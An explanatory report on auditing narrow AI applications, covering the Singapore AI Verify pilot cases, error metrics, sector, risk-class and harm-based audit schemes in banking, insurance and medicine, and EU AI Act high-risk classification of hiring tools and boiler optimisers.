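# AI Audits by Sector and Risk Class: How to Evaluate Narrow Applications

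## What audits of narrow AI applications are

An audit of a narrow AI application is a structured examination of an AI system that does one defined job, such as ranking job applicants, warning nurses that a patient may have sepsis, or answering a bank's customers. The auditor assesses the system against stated criteria and documents a judgment on whether it does the job well enough for the people and place it serves, and what harm follows when it fails. Some organisations commission these audits voluntarily, and some laws require them.

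Auditing software that runs on recent AI models is still a young practice. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications across ten industries, nearly all of them already live. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One of the 17 applications, a tool at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms.

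### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and assurance

The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested a hospital's tool that recommends when patients should come back after a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The tool uses a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps (small growths that sometimes turn into cancer), from the colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue the doctor removed. It then follows a set of American guidelines to recommend a follow-up interval. SoftServe used about 100 past reports, without patients' names, for which specialists had supplied the correct facts and recommendation. Its scripts compared the tool's facts with the specialists', then compared the recommendations.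 Sometimes the tool gave the right advice from wrong facts, because different findings can lead to the same interval. If SoftServe had checked only the advice, it would have counted those cases as successes.

All of this is *evaluation*, meaning tests or studies that measure how a system behaves. An *audit* uses evaluations as evidence, usually alongside documents, records and interviews. The auditor compares that evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and gives a judgment. For the hospital, the criteria might be that the tool follows the guidelines in a given share of cases and that a doctor checks every doubtful summary. The Singapore trial stopped short of an audit. Its ground rules limited it to technical testing, and the foundation did not ask to see the results.

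The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) states that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls that govern it. It also reports a concern about "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. This concern is reasonable, because an audit that any system could pass provides no useful information.

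A *conformity assessment* is a legal procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale or into use. The online technical vocabulary Electropedia defines the term more broadly, as any demonstration that a product, process, person or body fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection or certification. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, uses the term for showing that a "high-risk" system meets the Act's requirements for that class, which carries its heaviest duties short of a ban. If a tool like the hospital's fell into that class, a company would need a conformity assessment to sell it in Europe, and a test on 100 reports could be one piece of evidence in the file.

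*Assurance* is the broadest of these terms. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and lists bias audits, compliance audits and conformity assessments as assurance techniques. SoftServe's test, an audit that drew on it, the legal file and the report to the hospital's managers would all count as assurance. The guidance also says assurance needs agreed technical standards, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

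*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) follows accountancy in using "audit" only for an examination of outcomes, usually done after a system is in use to find faults. "Assurance" also covers the process that produced the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. I think the wider sense of "audit" suits narrow applications better, because a judgment on a single use can seldom rest on outcomes alone. An error rate that is tolerable when a doctor reads every summary may be intolerable when nobody does, and Changi General Hospital hoped to expand its tool without manual checking of each case.

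### What makes an application narrow

An application is narrow when its provider offers it for a defined job, to defined users, in a defined setting. The underlying model can still be general. The hospital's tool summarises two kinds of medical report, but it runs on a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with additional training. Claude can also draft contracts and write computer programs.

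Earlier audits rarely had to examine the model and the product separately, because a hospital or bank typically examined a system trained for a single task. A *general-purpose model*, by contrast, can do many kinds of tasks competently, and its maker usually releases it for other companies to build into products that the maker may know little about.

Under the EU AI Act, how narrow an application is depends on what its provider says it is for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left this definition unchanged. Because sales material counts, marketing can broaden a system's intended purpose without any change to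 the code. If a company advertised the colonoscopy summariser as an assistant for all hospital paperwork, the test on colonoscopy reports would cover only a small part of its intended purpose. The Act also defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so in law a system's performance is always relative to that purpose.

The same language model can pose different risks in different jobs. If an office uses it to draft marketing text, it may invent a product feature, make a promise the company cannot keep, or offend people, but an employee who reads the draft can throw it away. If a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records and a summary lists a 13-millimetre polyp as 3 millimetres, the patient's next colonoscopy may come years late. The model may be equally prone to garbling numbers in both jobs, but the risk depends on who relies on its output, for what,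 and whether anyone will notice a mistake in time.

Two of the Singapore tests are similar to this pair. One covers the hospital's tool, and the other covers a tool from the bank Standard Chartered that drafts personal emails for relationship managers to send to wealthy clients. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) reports that the accounting firm PwC checked the drafts for made-up or contradictory statements, as SoftServe had done in its own way at the hospital. PwC also checked for promissory language, mentions of restricted assets, coherence, and whether the email would hold a client's attention. It compared several drafts from the same inputs to see how much they differed. The hospital's colonoscopy summaries needed to match a guideline on polyps, but they didn't need to be engaging.

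The bank does not name its model, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison. Still, each deployer in the trial decided at the outset which risks mattered, and the other applications show the same pattern. For a tool that screens job candidates, the concern was unfair bias. For a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, it was offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, and for a coding assistant it was insecure code. Testers in the trial seldom used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, except to look for toxic or otherwise unsafe content, a risk that varies less between products.

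### The organisation, the model and the application

An auditor examining the hospital's tool can choose what to audit. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three options, and most later writing on the subject can be understood in terms of that division.

A *governance audit* examines an organisation's procedures, its quality management, and who is responsible for what. Auditors need deep access, including to staff and internal documents. A *model audit* examines a model's capabilities and limitations after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular job. An *application audit* examines the finished product, including whether its intended function is legal and ethically sound and what effects it has over time. The review of effects has to continue after launch, because language models behave unpredictably in some tasks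 and products built on them change.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to assess a model apart from any use, and they suggest two approaches. The auditor can inspect intrinsic features, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent, or test the model across many possible uses and combine the results using weights. The second approach seems more promising to them for judging performance, but its result depends heavily on the weights. A model with an excellent average over a hundred tasks may still be poor at measuring polyps, the only task a hospital needs it for.

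Their governance audits are for the companies that develop language models. They considered also auditing the firms that build products on top of those models, but decided this would be too hard because those firms are many and scattered. This leaves out something important for narrow applications, because whether the hospital's tool is safe depends partly on who at the hospital reads the summaries, who hears about mistakes, and who decides what to do when the supplier changes the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component in isolation and treat the result as a verdict on the whole. They are writing about the companies that develop the most advanced models, but the mistake is just as easy to make in a clinic.

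Under the EU Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. One organisation can be both. Changi General Hospital would be both the provider and the deployer of its tool, while Anthropic would be the provider of the underlying model. If the hospital had bought the tool from a software company, it would be only a deployer and would have to ask that company how the testing went.

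The *auditor* may work for the provider or come from outside. Internal auditors can see the data and code but have an interest in a good result, while external auditors have less to lose from a bad result but often lack the access they need. SoftServe was an external auditor that designed its tests with the hospital, a common compromise. *Regulators* set and enforce the rules. In the EU, they include market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. The United Kingdom leaves AI largely to existing sector regulators.

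The *affected person* is the patient, job applicant or tenant about whom the system produces an answer, and who may never know that it exists. Audits leave this party out most easily. Kim and colleagues include affected communities among the people an examiner should interview under their framework. They tried the framework on two real systems, one that tagged business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The eleven people they interviewed were managers, developers and, in the housing case, staff who used the system, but nobody was interviewed in the role of an affected person.

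### Counting errors

Most of the numbers in an audit are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. The hospital's results are confidential, so the counts here are invented. Suppose the tool is used on 1,000 patients, and specialists judge that 100 of them need to come back early.

| | Tool advises early return | Tool advises normal interval | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient needs early return | 90 | 10 | 100 |
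| Patient does not | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 10 patients the tool missed are *false negatives*, and the 45 it called back unnecessarily are *false positives*. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the problem whom the tool catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the problem whom the tool correctly does not call back, here 855 out of 900, or 95%.

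Overall accuracy is 94.5%, but a tool that advised the normal interval for everybody would score 90% and catch no one. Auditors therefore measure the two kinds of error separately. Which kind matters more depends on the use. Here, a missed patient may develop cancer, while a needless colonoscopy takes a day and involves some discomfort and a small medical risk.

Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured figure. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If a tool catches 90 of 100 patients who need an early return, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a range from about 83% to 94%. A smaller test with the same proportions but only 100 patients in total would include 10 who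 need an early return. If the tool catches 9 of them, sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the tool could be missing more than a third of the patients who need an early return. SoftServe had about 100 reports, and the AI Verify Foundation gives 1,000 as the number needed to predict accuracy in real use.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If every report in the sample comes from one hospital, with that hospital's abbreviations and phrasing, the interval does not reflect the possibility that the tool will do worse elsewhere.

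### One use or many

Many general-purpose models go through a good deal of testing before any hospital or bank uses them, especially the most capable ones, called frontier models. This raises the question of how much of that testing carries over to applications built on them. Brundage and colleagues, who are arguing for frontier audits, hold that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model as well. That looks slightly too strong. SoftServe's comparison is good evidence about those 100 reports, regardless of what anyone knows about Claude. But it is no evidence about how the tool would treat a report with hostile instructions hidden in the text, because SoftServe didn't test for that. Someone who had attacked the model in many different ways might have a fair idea.

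Tests of general models also need to be supplemented by audits of specific applications. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings still need their own assessments, and the AI Verify Foundation calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable products. A general test of a language model can't determine how many misread polyps a clinic can tolerate, or whether its doctors will notice the errors.

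What can an audit tied to one use show that a general evaluation of the model cannot, and vice versa? The answer affects budgets as well as safety. The hospital's test took about 30 hours of staff time and the bank's about 620, and a deployer would like to know which part of that work, if any, repeats what the model's developer has already established.

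## Dividing audits by sector, by risk class or by kind of harm

The hospital's colonoscopy tool could be audited in three ways. A medical regulator might require an audit because the tool gives medical advice. A general AI law might require one because a mistake could cost a life. Or the hospital might hire a firm that checks language models for made-up facts and runs much the same test for banks and law offices. Governments and audit firms have built schemes of all three kinds, and the choice affects who does the audit, how strict it is and what it tests.

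### By sector

Banking has one of the longest records. American supervisors have had guidance since 2011 on *model risk*, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers how a bank should develop, validate and monitor its models, including those supplied by vendors, and who should be accountable for them. A validator examines whether the reasoning behind a model is sound and compares its predictions with what happened. If a credit-scoring model expected 3% of a group of borrowers to default and 6% did, the comparison would reveal the error even if the reasoning had seemed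 sound.

Sector schemes benefit from supervisors who already know the industry. Bank examiners, for example, know what a default costs, can ask for records, and already visit the banks.

The new guidance, however, applies only to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are changing fast. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

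For some months, a national bank had new guidance on validating a credit score but nothing equivalent for a chatbot. Examiners still asked about chatbots, and CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that they were questioning banks about vendors, client data and "kill switches", relying on existing rules on model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection.

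In November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the government's new term for artificial intelligence in general, adopted under an executive order. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework has 16 topics under six headings, including permitted use, recovery from failure and independent testing of controls. Examiners should also look closely at human checks, which provide little oversight if reviewers must approve actions too quickly to consider them or cannot stop an action. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

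US states supervise insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a 12-state pilot, begun in March 2026, of a shared tool for examining insurers' use of AI. The NAIC has since renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, partly to make clear that it is not a certificate or a rating. It consists of four optional sets of questions about the AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, its high-risk models, and the data in those models.

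The latest draft shows how a sector's knowledge and its lobbying both shape an audit. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the working group received more than 20 comment letters on the previous draft and planned to present this one for adoption in mid-November. Examiners may now skip certain simple predictive models because regulators already review them when insurers file their rates. This sensibly avoids repeating work. But the working group also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", where an apparently neutral fact such as a postcode stands in for something like race. Industry groups had opposed the question, though an auditor looking for unequal treatment would want it restored.

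The models that insurance examiners may skip include *generalised linear models*, which add up weighted factors, such as a driver's age and mileage, and convert the total into a prediction. Many traditional credit scores work this way, so the bank guidance covers these models. It leaves out AI assistants, which an insurance examiner may ask about. A company that sells both loans and insurance would therefore face nearly opposite priorities for the same two tools.

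Supervisors within one sector can also duplicate each other's work. States supervise many banks and other lenders, and in September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework. The National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) notes that each state will decide how much of it to adopt. Michigan and Connecticut have issued separate guidance, according to the Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A lender licensed in several states could have to answer much the same questions several times, in different formats.

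Medical device law has a different weakness, because it applies only to products that count as devices. A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A tool like Changi General Hospital's, which processes reports rather than images, might be exempt while doctors check its summaries. If the hospital stopped the checks, as it hopes to do, the tool might become a regulated device without any change to its code. An insurer that used similar software to decide whether to pay for a patient's next colonoscopy would answer to insurance examiners instead.

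In the United Kingdom, existing regulators apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, to AI within their own fields. These regulators include the Financial Conduct Authority, which covers financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which covers medical devices. This approach works less well for a tool that ranks job applicants, because no British regulator is responsible for recruitment as such. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, but neither has to approve hiring software before employers use it.

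### By risk class

A risk-class scheme makes audits stricter for systems that could do more harm. The EU AI Act bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Because the Act covers many sectors, it applies to a hiring tool that has no regulator of its own.

Risk classes can also be used within a sector. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes a new bank framework with four illustrative tiers, based on a system's possible consequences and autonomy rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may belong in a higher-risk tier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

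| Scheme | What determines the class | Least serious class | Most serious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Risk to patients and the controls needed to make the device safe and effective | Class I: general rules, usually no review before sale | Class III: approval before sale, normally with clinical evidence |
| Canadian federal automated decisions | Score on a questionnaire about the decision's effects | Level I: little or no impact, reversible and brief | Level IV: very high impact, irreversible and lasting |
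| Industrial safety functions | How far the function must reduce a physical risk | SIL 1: fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times it must act | SIL 4: fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times |
| US bank examiners' tiers for generative and agentic AI | Possible consequences and autonomy | Tier 4: human control, no exposed customer or financial data | Tier 1: possible customer or financial impact, significant autonomy |

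Risk classes are not all numbered in the same direction. Level 1 is the mildest class for a Canadian official, but Tier 1 is the most serious for an American bank examiner.

Industrial control has the most exact of these schemes. The international standard IEC 61508 assigns a *safety integrity level* (SIL) to an automatic safety function, such as a valve that closes when pressure gets too high. Suppose pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it must close (5,000 ÷ 10). That requires SIL 2, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

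This gives the engineer a testable target, though it is easier to show that a valve misses the target than that it meets it. Even with no failures, a tester needs about 1,500 independent trials to be 95% confident that the valve fails less than once in 500.

Most AI schemes have no such number. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems and leaves providers to declare the level they achieve. One reason is that people disagree about what counts as an unfair loan refusal and how many a bank may make, whereas a burst tank is easy to recognise.

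Canada also uses numbers, but to choose the class. A federal department that wants to automate a decision about a person or business fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score, as a share of the maximum, determines the level, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system at 55% would start in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. After the reduction it would fall into Level II, where it may decide alone. Precautions should count, but here they can remove the requirement for a human decision, which is itself an important precaution. The department also assesses its own system, although it has to publish the result.

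Any scheme with only a few classes will group very different systems together. Most AI-based medical devices in the United States are in Class II, whether they flag a possible stroke on a scan or measure the heart's pumping. Standard Chartered's email tool is hard to place in the bank tiers. A relationship manager sends every message, so the tool has little autonomy, but it does not fit the lowest tier if it uses clients' financial data. It would then fall in the middle with many systems that have little in common with it.

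A bigger limitation is that a risk class indicates how thorough an audit should be, but not which harms to test for. In the EU, software that ranks job applicants and software that assesses claims for welfare benefits can both be high-risk. The first might favour men over equally qualified women, and the second might wrongly cut off somebody's income. The providers of both would have to keep technical records and arrange human oversight, but the two systems would need different tests.

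### By kind of harm

An auditor can instead start from what can go wrong and use a test designed for it. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has organised its method this way. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 70 risks in ten categories, such as bias, privacy and security. It splits a risk into two entries if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. As a result, much of the taxonomy is also a list of tests that someone could run.

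The main advantage of dividing audits by kind of harm is that auditors can reuse tests. To see whether a system leaks personal data, an auditor can put somebody's email address where the model can read it, try with increasing pressure to make the model reveal it to another person, and count how often it does. The procedure is much the same whether a bank or a school uses the model. Eticas has audited more than 50 systems in 12 sectors, which suggests that a common method can work across sectors, although that count does not show how much each test had to change.

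One harm test can also serve several sets of rules. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the data-leak test to seven outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act, a private standard called AIUC-1 and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They argue that it provides evidence for all seven "at the conceptual level". That qualification is important because the relevant clause of the EU Act concerns attacks on confidentiality, which are only part of the risk. An authority would also want to know whether the auditor had tested the actual product under realistic conditions.

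Audits with the same label can also involve different tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide bias into three types that need different methods. An auditor who suspects that a system gives worse results to some groups needs data on those groups and statistical analysis. To check for demeaning portrayals, the auditor has to read the system's output closely and consult the people portrayed. For bias that grows over time, the auditor has to repeat the audit. A company that buys a "bias audit" should find out which of these it is getting.

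Generic tests are weakest where the meaning of a result depends on the setting. A bank's telephone assistant that reads a customer's own address back to her may be doing its job, but a crude leak test would count it as a failure. In a regulated setting, though, even one leak to the wrong person may be too many. Insurance regulators have similar trouble defining an adverse result for a consumer. The Legal 500 reports that insurers wanted the NAIC's definition limited to results that break a regulatory standard, because a lawful premium increase could otherwise qualify. The working group left the definition as it was. A statistician can measure how often premiums rise for older customers, but cannot tell from that which increases are lawful.

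Some harms hardly exist outside one sector. An auditor working from a general list of AI harms could easily forget to check for promissory language, which PwC looked for in Standard Chartered's emails, but a bank's compliance officer would think of it immediately.

### Combining the three

Most working schemes already mix these divisions. Medical regulators sort the devices in their sector into risk classes, and the OCC's examiners look at customer harm and security within a banking framework. The four-layer architecture that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe combines the divisions more deliberately, to separate work that auditors can reuse from work they must redo.

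Layer 1 holds the common foundations, including the list of risks, the grading rules, the report format and a model of how deep an audit should go. Layer 2 contains methods for each type of technology, such as language models or systems that score people. These methods specify what to test, how to measure it and how serious a given result is. Layer 3 consists of sector annexes, which adjust Layer 2 for sectors whose own patterns are strong enough to justify an annex. Layer 4 is the individual audit, with a particular system, its data and whatever access the auditor has. The auditor starts there and draws on the other layers as needed.

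Suppose a bank wants to audit a language model that drafts credit memos, which assess whether a borrower is likely to repay. The auditor would take definitions of invented content and data leakage from Layer 1. Layer 2 would supply a test that gives the model documents with known figures and counts how many figures it gets wrong. A finance annex in Layer 3 might add that a wrong debt figure is worse than a wrong office address, and that lending law forbids certain grounds for refusing credit. In Layer 4 the auditor would test the model on this bank's borrowers and memo template, and find out whether the person who approves the loan reads anything besides the memo.

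This saves effort because auditors don't have to design a new error count for the next bank. PwC's test at Standard Chartered took hundreds of staff hours, so the time saved could be considerable. It also depends on other auditors being able to see the methods. Eticas publishes its established risk definitions but keeps most of its test designs and severity thresholds private, so a second firm could use the same risk names and still grade the same system differently.

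The architecture has no separate layer for a legal risk class. One would fit most naturally in the choice of audit depth in Layer 1, so that a minor drafting tool gets a few standard checks and a system that refuses loans gets a long examination. The company's worked example for data leaks also does not test the sector annex, because it applies Layer 2 thresholds unchanged to published benchmark results for an older version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The example shows how an auditor can turn a named risk into a graded result, but not how a sector would change the grade.

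Work by NIST and Carnegie Mellon University gives some indication of how much an annex should contain. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, asked 17 experts from the US financial sector about their top uses of AI, as the starting point for writing test scenarios. The experts' uses included six that the researchers developed further:

- defending against cyberattacks
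- helping software developers
- supporting internal call centres
- bringing together evidence of financial crime
- filing reports of suspicious activity
- generating credit memos

Choong and colleagues found that the first three were not specific to finance. Any company with programmers or a call centre might want the same thing. The other three are much closer to the work and obligations of financial firms.

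A finance annex should contain only what changes with the sector. If it started from the uses that bankers consider most important, half of it could be tests that belong in Layer 2. A test for insecure code, for example, should be available to hospitals and retailers as well. An auditor can count a call-centre assistant's wrong answers in the same way at a bank and an airline. The finance annex would list the wrong answers that matter most at a bank, such as those about fees, interest rates or account status.

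These results don't show that half of all AI auditing in finance is generic, because the sample was small and the experts discussed only internal uses. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reluctant to talk about customer-facing uses, and that the industry seems to regard those as riskier. Far more financial law applies to lending decisions and customer advice than to a coding assistant, so the annex would probably need to cover more if the list of uses were fuller. The researchers conclude that sectors can share evaluations built around common uses, but that each sector may still need to tailor some to its own problems.

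Governments face a similar choice about which work to share. In its 2024 report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) supported sector-specific rules and a stronger federal capacity to handle risks that cross sectors. Sector agencies know how AI is used in their sectors and have legal powers over the firms, but they don't see what happens in other sectors. The NTIA's proposals included a national registry of high-risk AI deployments, a database of incidents and help with common standards for audits and auditors. If the same language model misreads numbers in a hospital and a bank, two regulators with separate records may each see an isolated mistake. A shared database might let them notice the common cause.

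The proposals were only recommendations, but some sharing already happens without them. The state bank supervisors drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is meant for organisations in any sector, and on the financial industry's own adaptation of it. Recruitment in Britain has no equivalent body to write the annex. A vendor of hiring software there could borrow a very good general bias test but would have to decide largely for itself which jobs, applicants and comparisons the test should cover.

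## Deciding which risk class a system belongs to

A British vendor that also sells its hiring software in the EU first has to work out which risk class the EU AI Act puts the software in, because a high-risk system needs a file of evidence before it goes on sale and most other software does not. The high-risk class, defined in Article 6, covers two groups. The first is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI with a use on a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. Some systems in the second group are exempt, but not those that profile people.

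The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission's website still carried the draft in early December. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended some of the rules in the Act that the draft explains, and it prevails wherever the two differ.

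Four examples show how the rules apply: software that ranks CVs, software that only reformats them, a general chatbot that an employer uses to screen CVs, and a program that tunes combustion in a gas boiler.

### What the provider offers the system for

A provider has to classify its system before selling it or putting it into service. The class depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider claims in its advertising.

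This makes general-purpose products difficult to classify. If a provider presents its product as broadly useful and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when the product can perform them and people are likely to use it that way. For example, excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a company whose website shows the product shortlisting applicants.

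### The product route

The product route has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a *safety component* of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product's design, its production or both. The listed laws cover products including toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

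A component can count as a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its cell. It can also count because its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

The boiler program adjusts combustion to save fuel. Under the July amendments, a system that serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, an exception added by the European Parliament and Council. The Commission's draft discusses this example. The optimiser is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. EU law usually requires an outside body to examine gas appliances, so this optimiser would be high-risk.

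Whether the optimiser is a safety component could depend on the boiler's design. If a separate conventional controller shuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes unsafe, regardless of what the optimiser does, a fault in the optimiser might only waste gas. Its provider could then argue that the optimiser is not a safety component. To check that argument, an auditor would need the boiler's design and an analysis of how its parts can fail. A program that only learns when a household likes the heating on is much easier to classify, because the worst result is a cold evening or a higher bill.

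Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following official standards, but this doesn't change the risk class. A toy with an AI safety component can be high-risk even if its maker assesses the toy itself. The July amendments do exclude products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### The use route

Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if it has one of the specific uses listed for that area.

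In banking, for example, the list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals. Standard Chartered's tool for drafting client emails does not seem to match any listed use. Software that rates only companies is also not listed, and the Commission would exclude it even when the software checks the finances of an owner who is backing the company's loan. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses, but a new and harmful use remains outside the class until the Commission adds it.

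The list clearly covers software that ranks CVs, because its employment part includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that the draft's high-risk examples also include software that scores applicants' answers and software that uses people's browsing patterns to target job adverts.

The Commission holds that hiring software stays in the same risk class even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because human review does not change what the software is for. The Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising to provide it. American bank examiners, however, may place a system in a milder tier when people control it. The Commission's position makes sense for hiring. If a recruiter receives 800 applications and reads only the 30 ranked highest, the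 software has in effect rejected the other 770, even if the recruiter alone makes the final choice.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if the provider intends it for at least one of these tasks:

- carrying out a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless somebody properly reviews it
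- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. It also reads them in light of their underlying principle, that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. For example, an exempt system may point an official to the law on a welfare benefit, but recommending whether to pay a particular claimant goes beyond preparing for the decision.

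Data Protection Report notes that the draft treats CV parsers, which only copy details such as job titles and dates into fixed fields, as listed systems that qualify for the exemption. A parser that also marked applications as "useful" or "less useful", or scored them, would be making a judgment that affects the decision, so the vendor could no longer call its task procedural.

Small differences in what a system does can change its risk class. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills may be exempt from the high-risk class. Software that works out the required skills itself from a rough outline is not exempt, presumably because those requirements affect who gets the job. Software that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so its provider doesn't need the exemption.

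#### Profiling

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, however minor its task. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting from a CV that a nurse will leave within a year is profiling, but copying "six years as a nurse" from the same CV into a table is not.

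The person being profiled need not be the job applicant. In an example from the Commission, a system that looks for inconsistencies in past recruitment decisions could qualify for the exemption. It no longer qualifies if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interviewed the candidates, because it is then profiling the recruiters.

#### Linked systems and agents

A vendor could try to stay out of the class by splitting a ranking tool into small programs, each with a harmless task. The Commission would assess the programs together if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions. If one agent collects applications, another summarises them and a third invites the best candidates to interview, the three together are a system for selecting people.

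The CV parser can be exempt when it is used on its own to fill in a table for a recruiter. If the vendor sells it as the first stage of a ranking tool, it would probably lose the exemption, because the ranking depends on its data. The Commission would still exempt a procedural function that is genuinely separable from the high-risk system, as long as it doesn't feed or structure outputs that materially influence individual cases. Providers may find it hard to tell when a function feeds such outputs, since even a recruiter's table affects which applications look strong.

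The draft gives little weight to the consequences when a minor tool fails. For example, if a parser can't read two-column CVs and leaves the work history blank, applicants who use that layout will appear to have no experience. The parser could still be exempt because its intended task is narrow. On the product route, the consequences of failure can make an optimiser high-risk, but the exemption has no equivalent test.

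Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A provider claiming the exemption only has to show that the system's task meets one of the four conditions and that the system does not profile anyone. It does not have to estimate the probability or severity of harm.

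### When an employer becomes the provider

The chatbot is the hardest of the four tools to classify, because the employer's duties depend partly on how another company describes its product. If a recruiter uploads 200 CVs to a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, the employer is using AI for a high-risk purpose. Selecting candidates is on the Annex III list, and choosing the best ten is more than a procedural task. Somebody should therefore have a provider's duties.

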